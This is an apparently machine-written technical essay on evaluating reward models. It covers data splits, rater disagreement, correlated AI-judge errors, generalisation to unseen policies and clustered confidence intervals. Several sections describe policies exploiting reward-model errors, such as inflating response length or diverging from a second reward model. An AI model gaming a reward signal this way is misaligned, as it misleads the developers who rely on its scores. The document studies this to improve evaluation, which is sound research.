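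Ecologists have had a similar dispute about evaluating maps. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, predicted forest biomass for a part of the Amazon where they could compare every prediction with a reference value. A random split estimated the error almost correctly when the sampled locations were spread at random over the area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Splits that kept test locations far from training locations overestimated the error in every case, because much of the map was close to a sampled location.

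Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that most real maps fall between these extremes. They recommend a split in which the test locations are about as far from the training locations as the places the model will predict. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to measure how similar each prompt in actual use is to the nearest training prompt, then build a test set with the same range of similarities.

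A random split is correct if the reward model will be used on the same clusters in the same proportions. Kapoor and Narayanan count overlap between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. This exception matters for reward models because developers may train a policy on the same prompts they used for the reward model. They also have a reason to keep the two sets of prompts similar, since Malik and colleagues found that the trained policy did much worse when the reward model had been trained on a different mixture of prompts.

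Even then, the policy will write new responses to those prompts. The right test therefore allows prompts to cross the split but not responses:

| What the reward model will score | What the split should separate |
|---|---|
| Prompts from new users | Users |
| New prompts from existing users | Earlier prompts (training) from later ones (test) |
| New responses to the training prompts | Responses |

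Keeping training and test responses separate discards many comparisons. With nine responses to a prompt, a developer could put six in the training set and three in the test set. That leaves 15 training pairs and 3 test pairs, and the developer must discard the other 18 because each has one response in each set. A random split of all 36 pairs keeps every pair, but nearly every test pair would then contain responses that the model had already seen win or lose. Even with separate responses, the test set would come from the same policies as the training data, whereas the policy being trained will keep changing.

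## How well do reward models predict raters who did not label the training data?

When OpenAI tested reward models on raters who had labelled none of the training data, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. This suggests that reward models can predict the preferences of new raters who resemble the old ones, but it is weaker evidence about the general public, whose preferences usually matter more to a chatbot developer.

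### How a rater's habits reach the scores

A rater's strictness or narrow use of the scale doesn't change which of two responses wins, but a preference for long answers can. That preference favors the longer response whenever the rater compares a long response with a short one, so the rater's labels are correlated even after accounting for the responses' true scores.

A reward model trained on pooled labels mostly learns the preferences of the most prolific raters. Suppose 20 of 100 raters supply 80% of the comparisons. When two responses differ only in length, these 20 pick the longer one 70% of the time, while the other 80 pick it 30% of the time. The longer response then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of such comparisons, so the reward model scores longer responses higher. It correctly predicts 62% of these comparisons in a random held-out sample, because the prolific raters dominate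 the test data too, but only 38% for a rater chosen at random from the 100.

One common adjustment gives each rater a reliability β, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

A β near zero makes a rater's choices close to random. But as long as β is positive, every rater still favours the same response, so this adjustment can't represent a disagreement about length. Representing one requires scores that depend on the rater as well as the text.

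A reward model doesn't normally receive the rater's identity, but it may be able to infer it when raters write their own prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found a similar problem in three language-understanding datasets, including MNLI and CommonsenseQA, for which crowdworkers had written the examples. Models did better when given the writer's identifier, and the models could recognise the most prolific writers from the text. They often did worse on examples by writers who were not in the training data. The study is only indirect evidence about reward models. If raters only choose between responses to somebody else's prompt, the text contains far fewer clues to who they are.

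### InstructGPT's five groups

Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's raters into five groups. They trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out. With three random seeds, the models predicted the preferences of held-out raters with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for raters in the training groups.

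Neither accuracy figure could have been close to 100%, because the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If a share p of raters prefer the more popular response in a pair, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a model that always predicts the popular response is right with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, it is about 84%. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, p averages 72.6%. The best possible accuracy for a model that ignores who is rating is therefore between about 73% and 84%, assuming the same agreement rate in the test data. Even if the limit is 84%, disagreement among raters would account for more than half of the errors on the held-out group.

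The gap is probably only 2.8 points because OpenAI had made its raters alike through screening, training and shared written instructions. Screening may have mattered less than the instructions, because raters OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. But this is weak evidence that the two groups had similar tastes, because the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and people with quite different tastes can agree about a difference that large.

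The gap can also be small when individuals differ greatly, because the experiment measures how much the average taste changes from group to group. If half of every group liked long answers and half liked short ones, a model trained on four groups would predict the raters it was trained on as badly as those in the fifth group, and the gap would be zero.

Five groups give only a rough estimate even of that. If all of the roughly 40 contractors took part, each group had about eight people, and an average over eight can hide one person whose choices the model barely predicts. Repeating the training with three seeds helps measure randomness in training but adds no raters. The five training sets overlap heavily, since any two share three groups. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify whether the 72.4% comes from comparisons that the model had already trained on. If it does, memorisation explains part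 of the gap, and the effect of changing raters is even smaller than the gap.

### New participants in PRISM

Raj trained a reward model on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 participants and tested it on 5,402 pairs from 278 other participants. Its accuracy on the test pairs was 64.0%.

This is lower than InstructGPT's 69.6%, but the change of raters may not be the reason. Many PRISM pairs contain two similar responses from one language model, which makes them hard to judge. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so the test changed both the raters and the prompts. Isolating the effect of new raters would require the model's accuracy on new prompts from the 1,113 training participants. The same reward model reached 68.3% in an evaluation that covered nearly all participants, but most of them had supplied training data, and some of the pairs may have been in the training set.

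For participant j, Raj's adjustment for the use of the 0–100 scale is

predicted rating = αⱼ × reward model score + βⱼ,

where βⱼ (an offset, unrelated to the reliability β above) reflects how generous the participant is and αⱼ how widely they spread their ratings. The method, called empirical-Bayes shrinkage, combines each participant's own estimates with the average for all participants:

shrunk estimate = ωⱼ × participant's own estimate + (1 − ωⱼ) × average,

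ωⱼ = τ² / (τ² + Vⱼ).

τ² is the variance of the true values across participants, and Vⱼ is the error variance of this participant's estimate, which falls as they give more ratings. If Vⱼ equals τ², the shrunk estimate lies halfway between the participant's own estimate and the average. Four times as many ratings would cut Vⱼ to a quarter and raise ωⱼ to 0.8.

The typical error in predicting a rating fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points with one formula for everybody to 23.3 points with separate formulas and shrinkage. Separate formulas without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points. Pair accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because βⱼ cancels out of the difference between two scores and a positive αⱼ doesn't change the sign of that difference. One of the 1,394 participants in this analysis had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the result.

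Most of the improvement came from adjusting for generosity, which cancels out of comparisons. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. For a new rater with no ratings, ωⱼ is zero, so the method gives the same prediction as the common formula. Shrinkage did better than the common formula once a participant had given about five ratings, and did worse at about three. A developer could therefore use it to interpret ratings from regular users, but it wouldn't have raised the 64.0% on the 278 new participants.

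### Noise, taste or no opinion

Many standard methods treat disagreement between raters as noise. If it is noise, collecting more labels and averaging them is the best way to predict new raters' preferences. If people instead have stable differences in taste, averaging still estimates the average preference well, but that estimate may be wrong for a large share of individuals.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs that several people had judged. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disagreements and judged that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt had influenced more than 75% of them. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and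 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in a response, which a careless rater might miss, played a part less often, in 14% and 24% respectively.

Training a reward model on majority votes removes information about how much raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref. It gave its favoured response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where raters agreed and 66% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. On pairs where raters disagreed, its win probabilities were about as high as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label made the model less confident overall but still didn't separate the divisive pairs from the agreed ones. The researchers also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. These identified divisive pairs better, improving AUROC (the chance that a random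 divisive pair ranks above a random agreed one) by 0.16.

Raters who disagree about length may not have stable preferences. The person who chose the short answer might choose the long one next week. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many responses reflect no settled preference. One PRISM participant rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, 16.7% of the paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. A reward model can't reliably predict an inconsistent rater's choices, whether or not that rater labelled the training data.

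To measure inconsistency more generally, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's ratings within a theme / variance expected in equally large random sets of that rater's ratings.

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's judgments within a theme vary as much as their judgments of randomly chosen prompts. In a model of 2,216 ratios from 97 raters, the variance was 0.008 between raters and 0.036 between themes, with 0.026 explained by neither. Raters therefore account for about 11% of the total variance and themes for about half, which suggests that inconsistency depends more on the theme than on a few careless raters.

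A serious weakness of the ratio is that a theme with both mild and severe prompts will have a high ratio even if every rater is careful, which could explain much of the variance between themes. The small variance between raters also doesn't mean that they have similar preferences, since two people can be equally consistent while disagreeing about everything.

Removing inconsistent raters can still change the labels considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it flipped the majority verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation in their appendix, with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the raters came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering made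 the standard stricter as well as reducing noise. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Noise and taste probably both contribute. Telling them apart requires repeated judgments from identifiable raters, because taste makes a rater depart from the average in the same direction across many comparisons. How to handle taste depends on what the reward model is for. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a developer could aim for the average preference, a subgroup's preference or an individual's. An average makes sense for behaviour that has to be the same for everyone, provided the raters represent the people affected. It makes much less sense for the length of an answer, which a chatbot can easily vary from user to user.

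### Errors that raters share

Testing a reward model on held-out raters can't reveal a bias they share with the raters who labelled the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stressed raters come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation, which would be one such bias. If a share f of the labels come from raters under stress, and stress changes the chance of preferring a response by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ. With their illustrative values of 20% and 15 percentage points, the chance of preferring one response in an evenly matched pair would move from 50% to 53%. Held-out raters working for the same company under the same conditions would show the same shift, so the reward model would appear to predict new raters well. Timestamps and rater identifiers would allow a better test, because the hypothesis predicts that preferences drift during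 a work session and that several raters drift together.

Researchers have directly measured the errors that AI raters share. A dataset labelled by one AI model has only one rater, no matter how many comparisons it contains. GPT-4 labelled *UltraFeedback*, so a reward model's held-out accuracy on that dataset measures how well it predicts GPT-4's preferences, and is weak evidence of how well it predicts anyone else's.

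Using several AI models as raters helps less than it would if their votes were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the effective sample size formula to calculate how many independent votes, or effective votes, a panel of AI raters is worth. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another and on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product information for online shops.

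| Task | AI raters | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| RewardBench pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Product information | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

If the average correlation stayed the same, adding models could not raise the RewardBench panel above about 2.3 effective votes. A majority vote of its nine models was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel outperformed each of its members.

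Part of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per question at random from 100 people's labels. The draws were independent for any given question, yet the ten labels amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Question difficulty alone therefore reduced the number of effective votes by about half. The reduction was considerably larger for AI raters, which suggests that the models share tendencies in how they label.

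Other studies looked at which wrong answers models choose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

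Shared errors also make it risky to use a second AI model as the held-out rater. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, especially if they came from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A reward model trained on one AI model's labels and tested on another's could be overrated for the same reason.

Choosing the second model from a different family only partly reduces the problem. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a smaller difference, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, when they used the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether statements were true. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements,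 compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another way of reading the activations, the order reversed, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula for how often two raters are both wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

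If two AI raters each chose the worse response in 20% of comparisons and their errors were independent, they would both choose it in 4% of comparisons. With the correlations from *SynthAVE*, this rises to 12.5% for two raters from the same family and 9.4% for two from different families. Halving both error rates would reduce it to 5.8% even for raters from the same family, so in this example a developer gains more from using more accurate raters than from using raters from different families.

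## How well do reward models judge responses from policies absent from the training data?

In a direct test from 2025, reward models were four to six percentage points less accurate on responses from policies missing from their training data, while new prompts made almost no difference. The training data never includes responses from the policy that matters most, because developers create that policy by training a language model against the finished reward model.

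### How recognising a policy can pass for judging quality

Responses from one policy tend to have similar lengths, formatting and mistakes. If that policy usually wins its comparisons, a reward model can predict raters' choices from these traits without learning much about what makes a response good.

Suppose a dataset contains only comparisons between a strong policy and a weak one, and the strong policy wins 80% of them. A reward model that only detects which policy wrote a response, and scores the strong policy's higher, is right 80% of the time on a random split. Splitting by prompt or rater doesn't reveal this flaw, because the held-out comparisons are still between the same two policies. But if both responses come from the strong policy, the model has no basis for ranking them, so its accuracy is 50%.

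Another reward model that judges quality imperfectly might be right on 75% of the mixed comparisons and 70% of the comparisons between two responses from the strong policy. A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the detector, but reinforcement learning needs a model that can rank responses from the same policy.

In some datasets, a reward model can predict the label by detecting how each response was generated. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets, including RLCD, in which a language model generated the preferred and rejected responses under different instructions, such as an added request for unhelpful output. The label depends only on which instruction the language model received, so a reward model that could always detect the instruction would score 100%.

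Theory points the same way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if winning and losing responses come independently from two sources, the following score fits the data exactly:

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources produce response y. This score measures how strongly a response points to one source over the other. It rewards real quality if the sources differ in quality, but also any habit of style that happens to separate them.

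Length was the best-known example in early work. Singhal and colleagues' reward model was 61.5% accurate on WebGPT, a set of human judgments of long answers. When they balanced the training pairs by length, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, though part of the fall may be because balancing drops some comparisons. Training a policy against the original reward model raised its average response length from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length.

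A policy trained with a reward based on length alone beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for one trained with the learned reward model, although the AI raters that judged these comparisons may have favoured longer responses. Length stops being useful as training proceeds, because it can't separate good responses from bad ones once they are all long.

A reward model can also be biased toward one policy before it is trained on any comparisons. Malik and colleagues used many reward models to score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models built on the same language model ranked responses from that model, or a close relative, higher than the other groups did. The effect was small, but it persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data.

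### Tests with unseen policies

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new policies from the effect of new prompts. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from *UltraFeedback*, whose responses came from 17 language models, and then generated responses from four other models (Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral 7B). The same reward model, ArmoRM, labeled both the training pairs and the new responses.

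For most of the tests, they reported Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, accuracy is therefore (1 + tau) / 2. The table converts their results for the standard loss:

| Reward model | Same prompts, same policies | New prompts, same policies | Same prompts, new policies | New prompts, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
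| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

These results show that a split by prompt can miss a much larger loss. They aren't evidence that a random split of all pairs is safe, because the reward model hadn't seen the test responses, even those to training prompts.

Some of that loss may come from harder comparisons. The 17 original models ranged from Pythia 12B to GPT-4, so many pairs contained an obviously better response. The four new models are all small and tuned to follow instructions, and their responses are probably closer in quality. Training another reward model on the new models' responses, and testing it on their responses to other prompts, would show what accuracy is attainable on these comparisons.

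Hong and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each batch close to zero, which discourages extreme scores. For the larger Qwen model, it raised accuracy on new prompts with new policies from 79.4% to 80.5%. Accuracy on new prompts with familiar policies also rose, from 85.3% to 86.0%, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.5 percentage points.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that Hong and colleagues' design lacks in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They argue that benchmark accuracy can mislead because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses, which may differ greatly from the benchmark's. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and trained five reward models on the same prompts. For some prompts, the pair of responses came from the policy, and for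 the rest it came from *UltraFeedback*. ArmoRM again supplied the labels.

| Training prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on *UltraFeedback* responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who tested only on *UltraFeedback* responses would pick the reward model that is worst at judging the policy. That model's accuracy is 17.5 points lower on the policy's responses than on *UltraFeedback* responses. About 10 points of the drop reflect harder comparisons and about 7 reflect the absence of the policy's responses from the training data, since even the reward model trained entirely on those responses reaches just 66.0% on them. Compared with training only on the policy's responses, using *UltraFeedback* pairs for a quarter of the prompts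 lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points and raised accuracy on *UltraFeedback* by 10 points.

### Why the policy in training is a special case

Unlike a new prompt or rater, a policy trained against a reward model can't be a random draw from the same population as those in the training data, because training favours the responses that this reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Over randomly drawn responses, the average error is zero. But if a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average about 2.5 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to this increase, so on average the response is only about 1.25 points better than the mean, and the reward model overrates it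 by about 1.25 points. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, and can do so much more strongly.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a reward model overrates responses from policies trained against it. They split their base and rejection-sampling data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored the responses with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the model used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were less prone to this overrating than smaller ones.

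The divergence is good evidence that the policies had learned to exploit errors in the reward model used for training. The earlier agreement is much weaker evidence that the scores were right because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the two reward models may have made the same errors. Both halves of the preference data came from the same raters and policies, and the reward models had gone through the same earlier stages of training. If the raters overvalued confident answers, for example, both reward models would reward false confidence and still agree.

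In the 16-response example, a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first's gives the selected response an average score of 1.25, which is correct, so the gap between the two models' scores equals the whole inflation. If the models share half of their error variance, the second gives it about 1.9, and the gap is only half of the inflation. If they share all of it, the gap is zero even though the first model's score is still inflated.

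Only new human judgments can reveal the shared part. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training, and found that the reward model had considerably overestimated how strongly workers would prefer the later versions. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single responses added to conversations that earlier models had written, whereas in the workers' test the policies being compared wrote every reply. A policy therefore influences a comparison through the preceding turns as well as the two responses.

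### Does accuracy predict how well training works?

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Three of the reward models were poor ones, with benchmark scores of 42.0 or less. The other 14 fall into three groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
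|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data including Tulu comparisons | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork comparisons | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues call some of the reward models "off-policy", meaning that their base model or training prompts differ from the policy's. The Llama-based reward models all trained on the Tulu comparisons, which include responses from the policy, so their poor results can't be due to the policy's absence from the data.

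The Skywork group comes closer to testing the effect of missing policies, because its comparisons exclude the Tulu data and the policy responses in it. But those comparisons also come from different prompts, and two reward models are too few to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the missing policies.

Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from the policy before training, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores. The three Llama-based models beat all the others in the table at this task, so their weakness may have emerged only as the policy moved away from its starting point.

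Another possible cause is the spread of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement grows in proportion to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. They tested the prediction by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing the order of any responses. The compressed version had perfect accuracy, since ArmoRM defined the right answers, but it improved the Pythia policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Because the variance depends on which responses the policy writes, a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Accuracy still matters, since training for longer against an inaccurate reward model can eventually make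 the policy worse.

### Connectivity between training and test comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to measure how well a set of training comparisons covers the responses that a reward model will have to judge. They consider every pair of candidate reward models, f and g, and define

connectivity = the smallest value of (mean squared disagreement between f and g on training comparisons) / (variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt).

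The disagreement between two reward models f and g on a comparison is the difference between the score gaps they assign to it. When connectivity is low, f and g can give almost identical score gaps on the training data and still score the test responses very differently.

Suppose every response from a policy has the same score, and the training data contains comparisons of policy A with B and of C with D, but none between the two pairs. If g is the same as f except that it scores C and D one point higher, both models make identical predictions on the training comparisons. The connectivity is therefore zero, and more data of this kind cannot show whether A is better than C. If one comparison in ten is instead between B and C, the mean squared disagreement is 0.1. The variance of f − g across the four policies is 0.25, so the ratio for this f and g rises to 0.4.

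Real reward models score responses by their features, so what they learn from one policy's responses carries over to other policies that write similar text. Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in the learned score gaps and prove that this bound is inversely proportional to connectivity. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the size of the score gap between two responses, because a small error can reverse a small gap.

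They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on *UltraFeedback*, with labels from another reward model:

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| *UltraFeedback* | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why SHP did better than the two datasets above it despite its smaller margin. But PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and the four datasets differ in prompts and raters as well as policies. With so few datasets, connectivity is best treated as a warning sign when it is very low. Its main advantage is that a developer could calculate it for the current policy's responses without paying raters, because the formula contains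 no preference labels.

### Few policies are few clusters

A dataset with a million comparisons among four policies still has only four policies from which to generalise. Suppose each test comparison contains two responses from the same policy, and the reward model's correctness has an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between comparisons within a policy. The effective sample size for a claim about new policies then can't exceed 4/0.05, or 80 comparisons. At 70% accuracy, that gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. With 17 policies, the limit would be 340 comparisons and the interval about ±5 points.

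Hong and colleagues' test has the same limit. It covers thousands of prompts but only four new policies, and a different four might have produced a much smaller or larger drop.

Policies are also related to one another, so counting them overstates their variety. Many of the 17 models that generated the *UltraFeedback* responses are versions of Llama 2, and the successive policies in Anthropic's online data all derive from one language model. Sampling more policies would give a more precise estimate of a reward model's average accuracy on unfamiliar policies, but the policy trained against the reward model would still not be a random draw from those policies.

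### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's responses as the policy changes, and use some for testing and the rest for retraining the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week in their online stage. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

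Bai and colleagues' final reward model had an accuracy of 74% on held-out comparisons from the base data, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the online policies. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so the decline doesn't come from policies missing from the training data. They attribute it to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Low accuracy on comparisons from a new policy therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model has failed to generalise. A developer could test whether it has by retraining it on some of those comparisons and measuring how much its accuracy on the rest improves.

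Fresh data improved the policy trained against the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base data and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 from each of the three stages. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture. Dataset size can't explain this preference, but the workers who supplied the comparisons had also changed between stages.

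Bai and colleagues used the two-halves test as a substitute for collecting more human feedback, which they call "slow and expensive". Their online stage produced about 4,400 comparisons a week. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within ±2 points takes about 2,000 independent comparisons, or 4,000 with a design effect of 2. Testing alone could then use up most of a week's comparisons, by which time the policy would be due for another update.

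The benefit for testing is also uncertain, since Wen and colleagues (2024) found that sampling test responses from the optimised policy didn't consistently make the reward model's accuracy a better predictor of training results. AI raters could label fresh responses much faster than people, but they may make the same errors as the reward model.

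## How should a confidence interval for reward model accuracy be computed?

A confidence interval for a reward model's accuracy should reflect how much results vary between clusters. The textbook formula uses only the variation between individual comparisons. A cluster-robust standard error accounts for the variation between clusters by adding one sum to the calculation. It works well for a test set with hundreds of prompts, but gives intervals that are too short when there are few relevant clusters, such as 20 raters or six policies.

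### Twelve comparisons by hand

The binomial standard error, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n), leaves out the covariance between every two comparisons. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends puts back the covariances within clusters and assumes that those between clusters are zero. It can be written as

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of S² over all clusters),

where S adds up (result − accuracy) over the comparisons in one cluster, with a result of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Multiplying out S² gives each comparison's squared deviation, which is all that the binomial formula uses, plus the products for different comparisons in the cluster, which estimate their covariances.

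Suppose a developer tests a reward model on three comparisons for each of four prompts. The model gets eight of the twelve right, so its accuracy is 66.7%. Each right answer adds 1/3 to S, and each wrong one subtracts 2/3.

| Prompt | Results | S | S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right, right, right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | right, right, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong, wrong, wrong | −2 | 4 |

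The S² column adds up to 6, so the clustered standard error is √6/12, or 20.4 percentage points. The binomial standard error is 13.6 points. Clustering makes the interval 1.5 times as wide, mostly because of the three errors on prompt 4.

In the real evaluations Miller analysed, accounting for clustering widened the confidence interval most where the clusters were largest. The 95% interval grew from ±0.9 to ±2.6 points on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but hardly changed on RACE-H, which has about three. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

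Clustering can also narrow an interval. If the reward model had got exactly two comparisons right on every prompt, every S would be zero, and so would the clustered standard error. Real data can come close to this when each cluster contains the same mixture of easy and hard comparisons. For example, Kirin's small neural network favoured whichever response came first, so testing it on both orders and counting them as separate comparisons would usually give one right and one wrong result per pair. The binomial formula would treat that difference as random noise, although it is the same in every pair and adds nothing to the uncertainty. With only a few clusters, however, the interval may be narrower by chance.

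### Prompts crossed with raters

When clusters are nested, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (a different Miller), advise clustering at the highest level. In PRISM, where each conversation belongs to one participant, that means clustering by participant. For crossed clusters, they compute three variances and combine them:

two-way variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by rater − variance clustered by prompt and rater together.

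The last term groups comparisons only if they share both a prompt and a rater. The first two terms each count those comparisons, so the formula subtracts them once. If no rater judges a prompt twice, the last term is the binomial variance. In the earlier example of 8,000 comparisons, clustering by prompt multiplies the binomial variance by 2.4 and clustering by rater multiplies it by 8.98. The two-way variance is therefore 2.4 + 8.98 − 1 = 10.38 times the binomial variance, which matches the design effect.

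The subtraction can give misleading results in small samples. Suppose three raters each judged one of the three comparisons on every prompt in the table above, and the reward model agreed with them on three, three and two of the four prompts. The squared sums by rater add up to 0.67, and the binomial term is 2.67. The total falls from 6 to 6 + 0.67 − 2.67 = 4, and the standard error falls from 20.4 to 16.7 points. The model's agreement rates with the three raters happen to be closer together than expected by chance, so the formula estimates a negative covariance between comparisons by the same rater.

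In extreme cases the estimated variance is negative. Cameron and colleagues rarely saw this, and mainly when there were very few clusters and no real need for two-way clustering. They suggest using the largest of the one-way standard errors instead. That would be sensible in this example too, even though the estimated variance is positive.

Two-way averages also don't always follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. This can happen when a rater's taste matters only in combination with some feature of the prompt and otherwise averages out. Chiang and Sasaki (2023) prove in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* that the usual normal interval is still justified under mild conditions.

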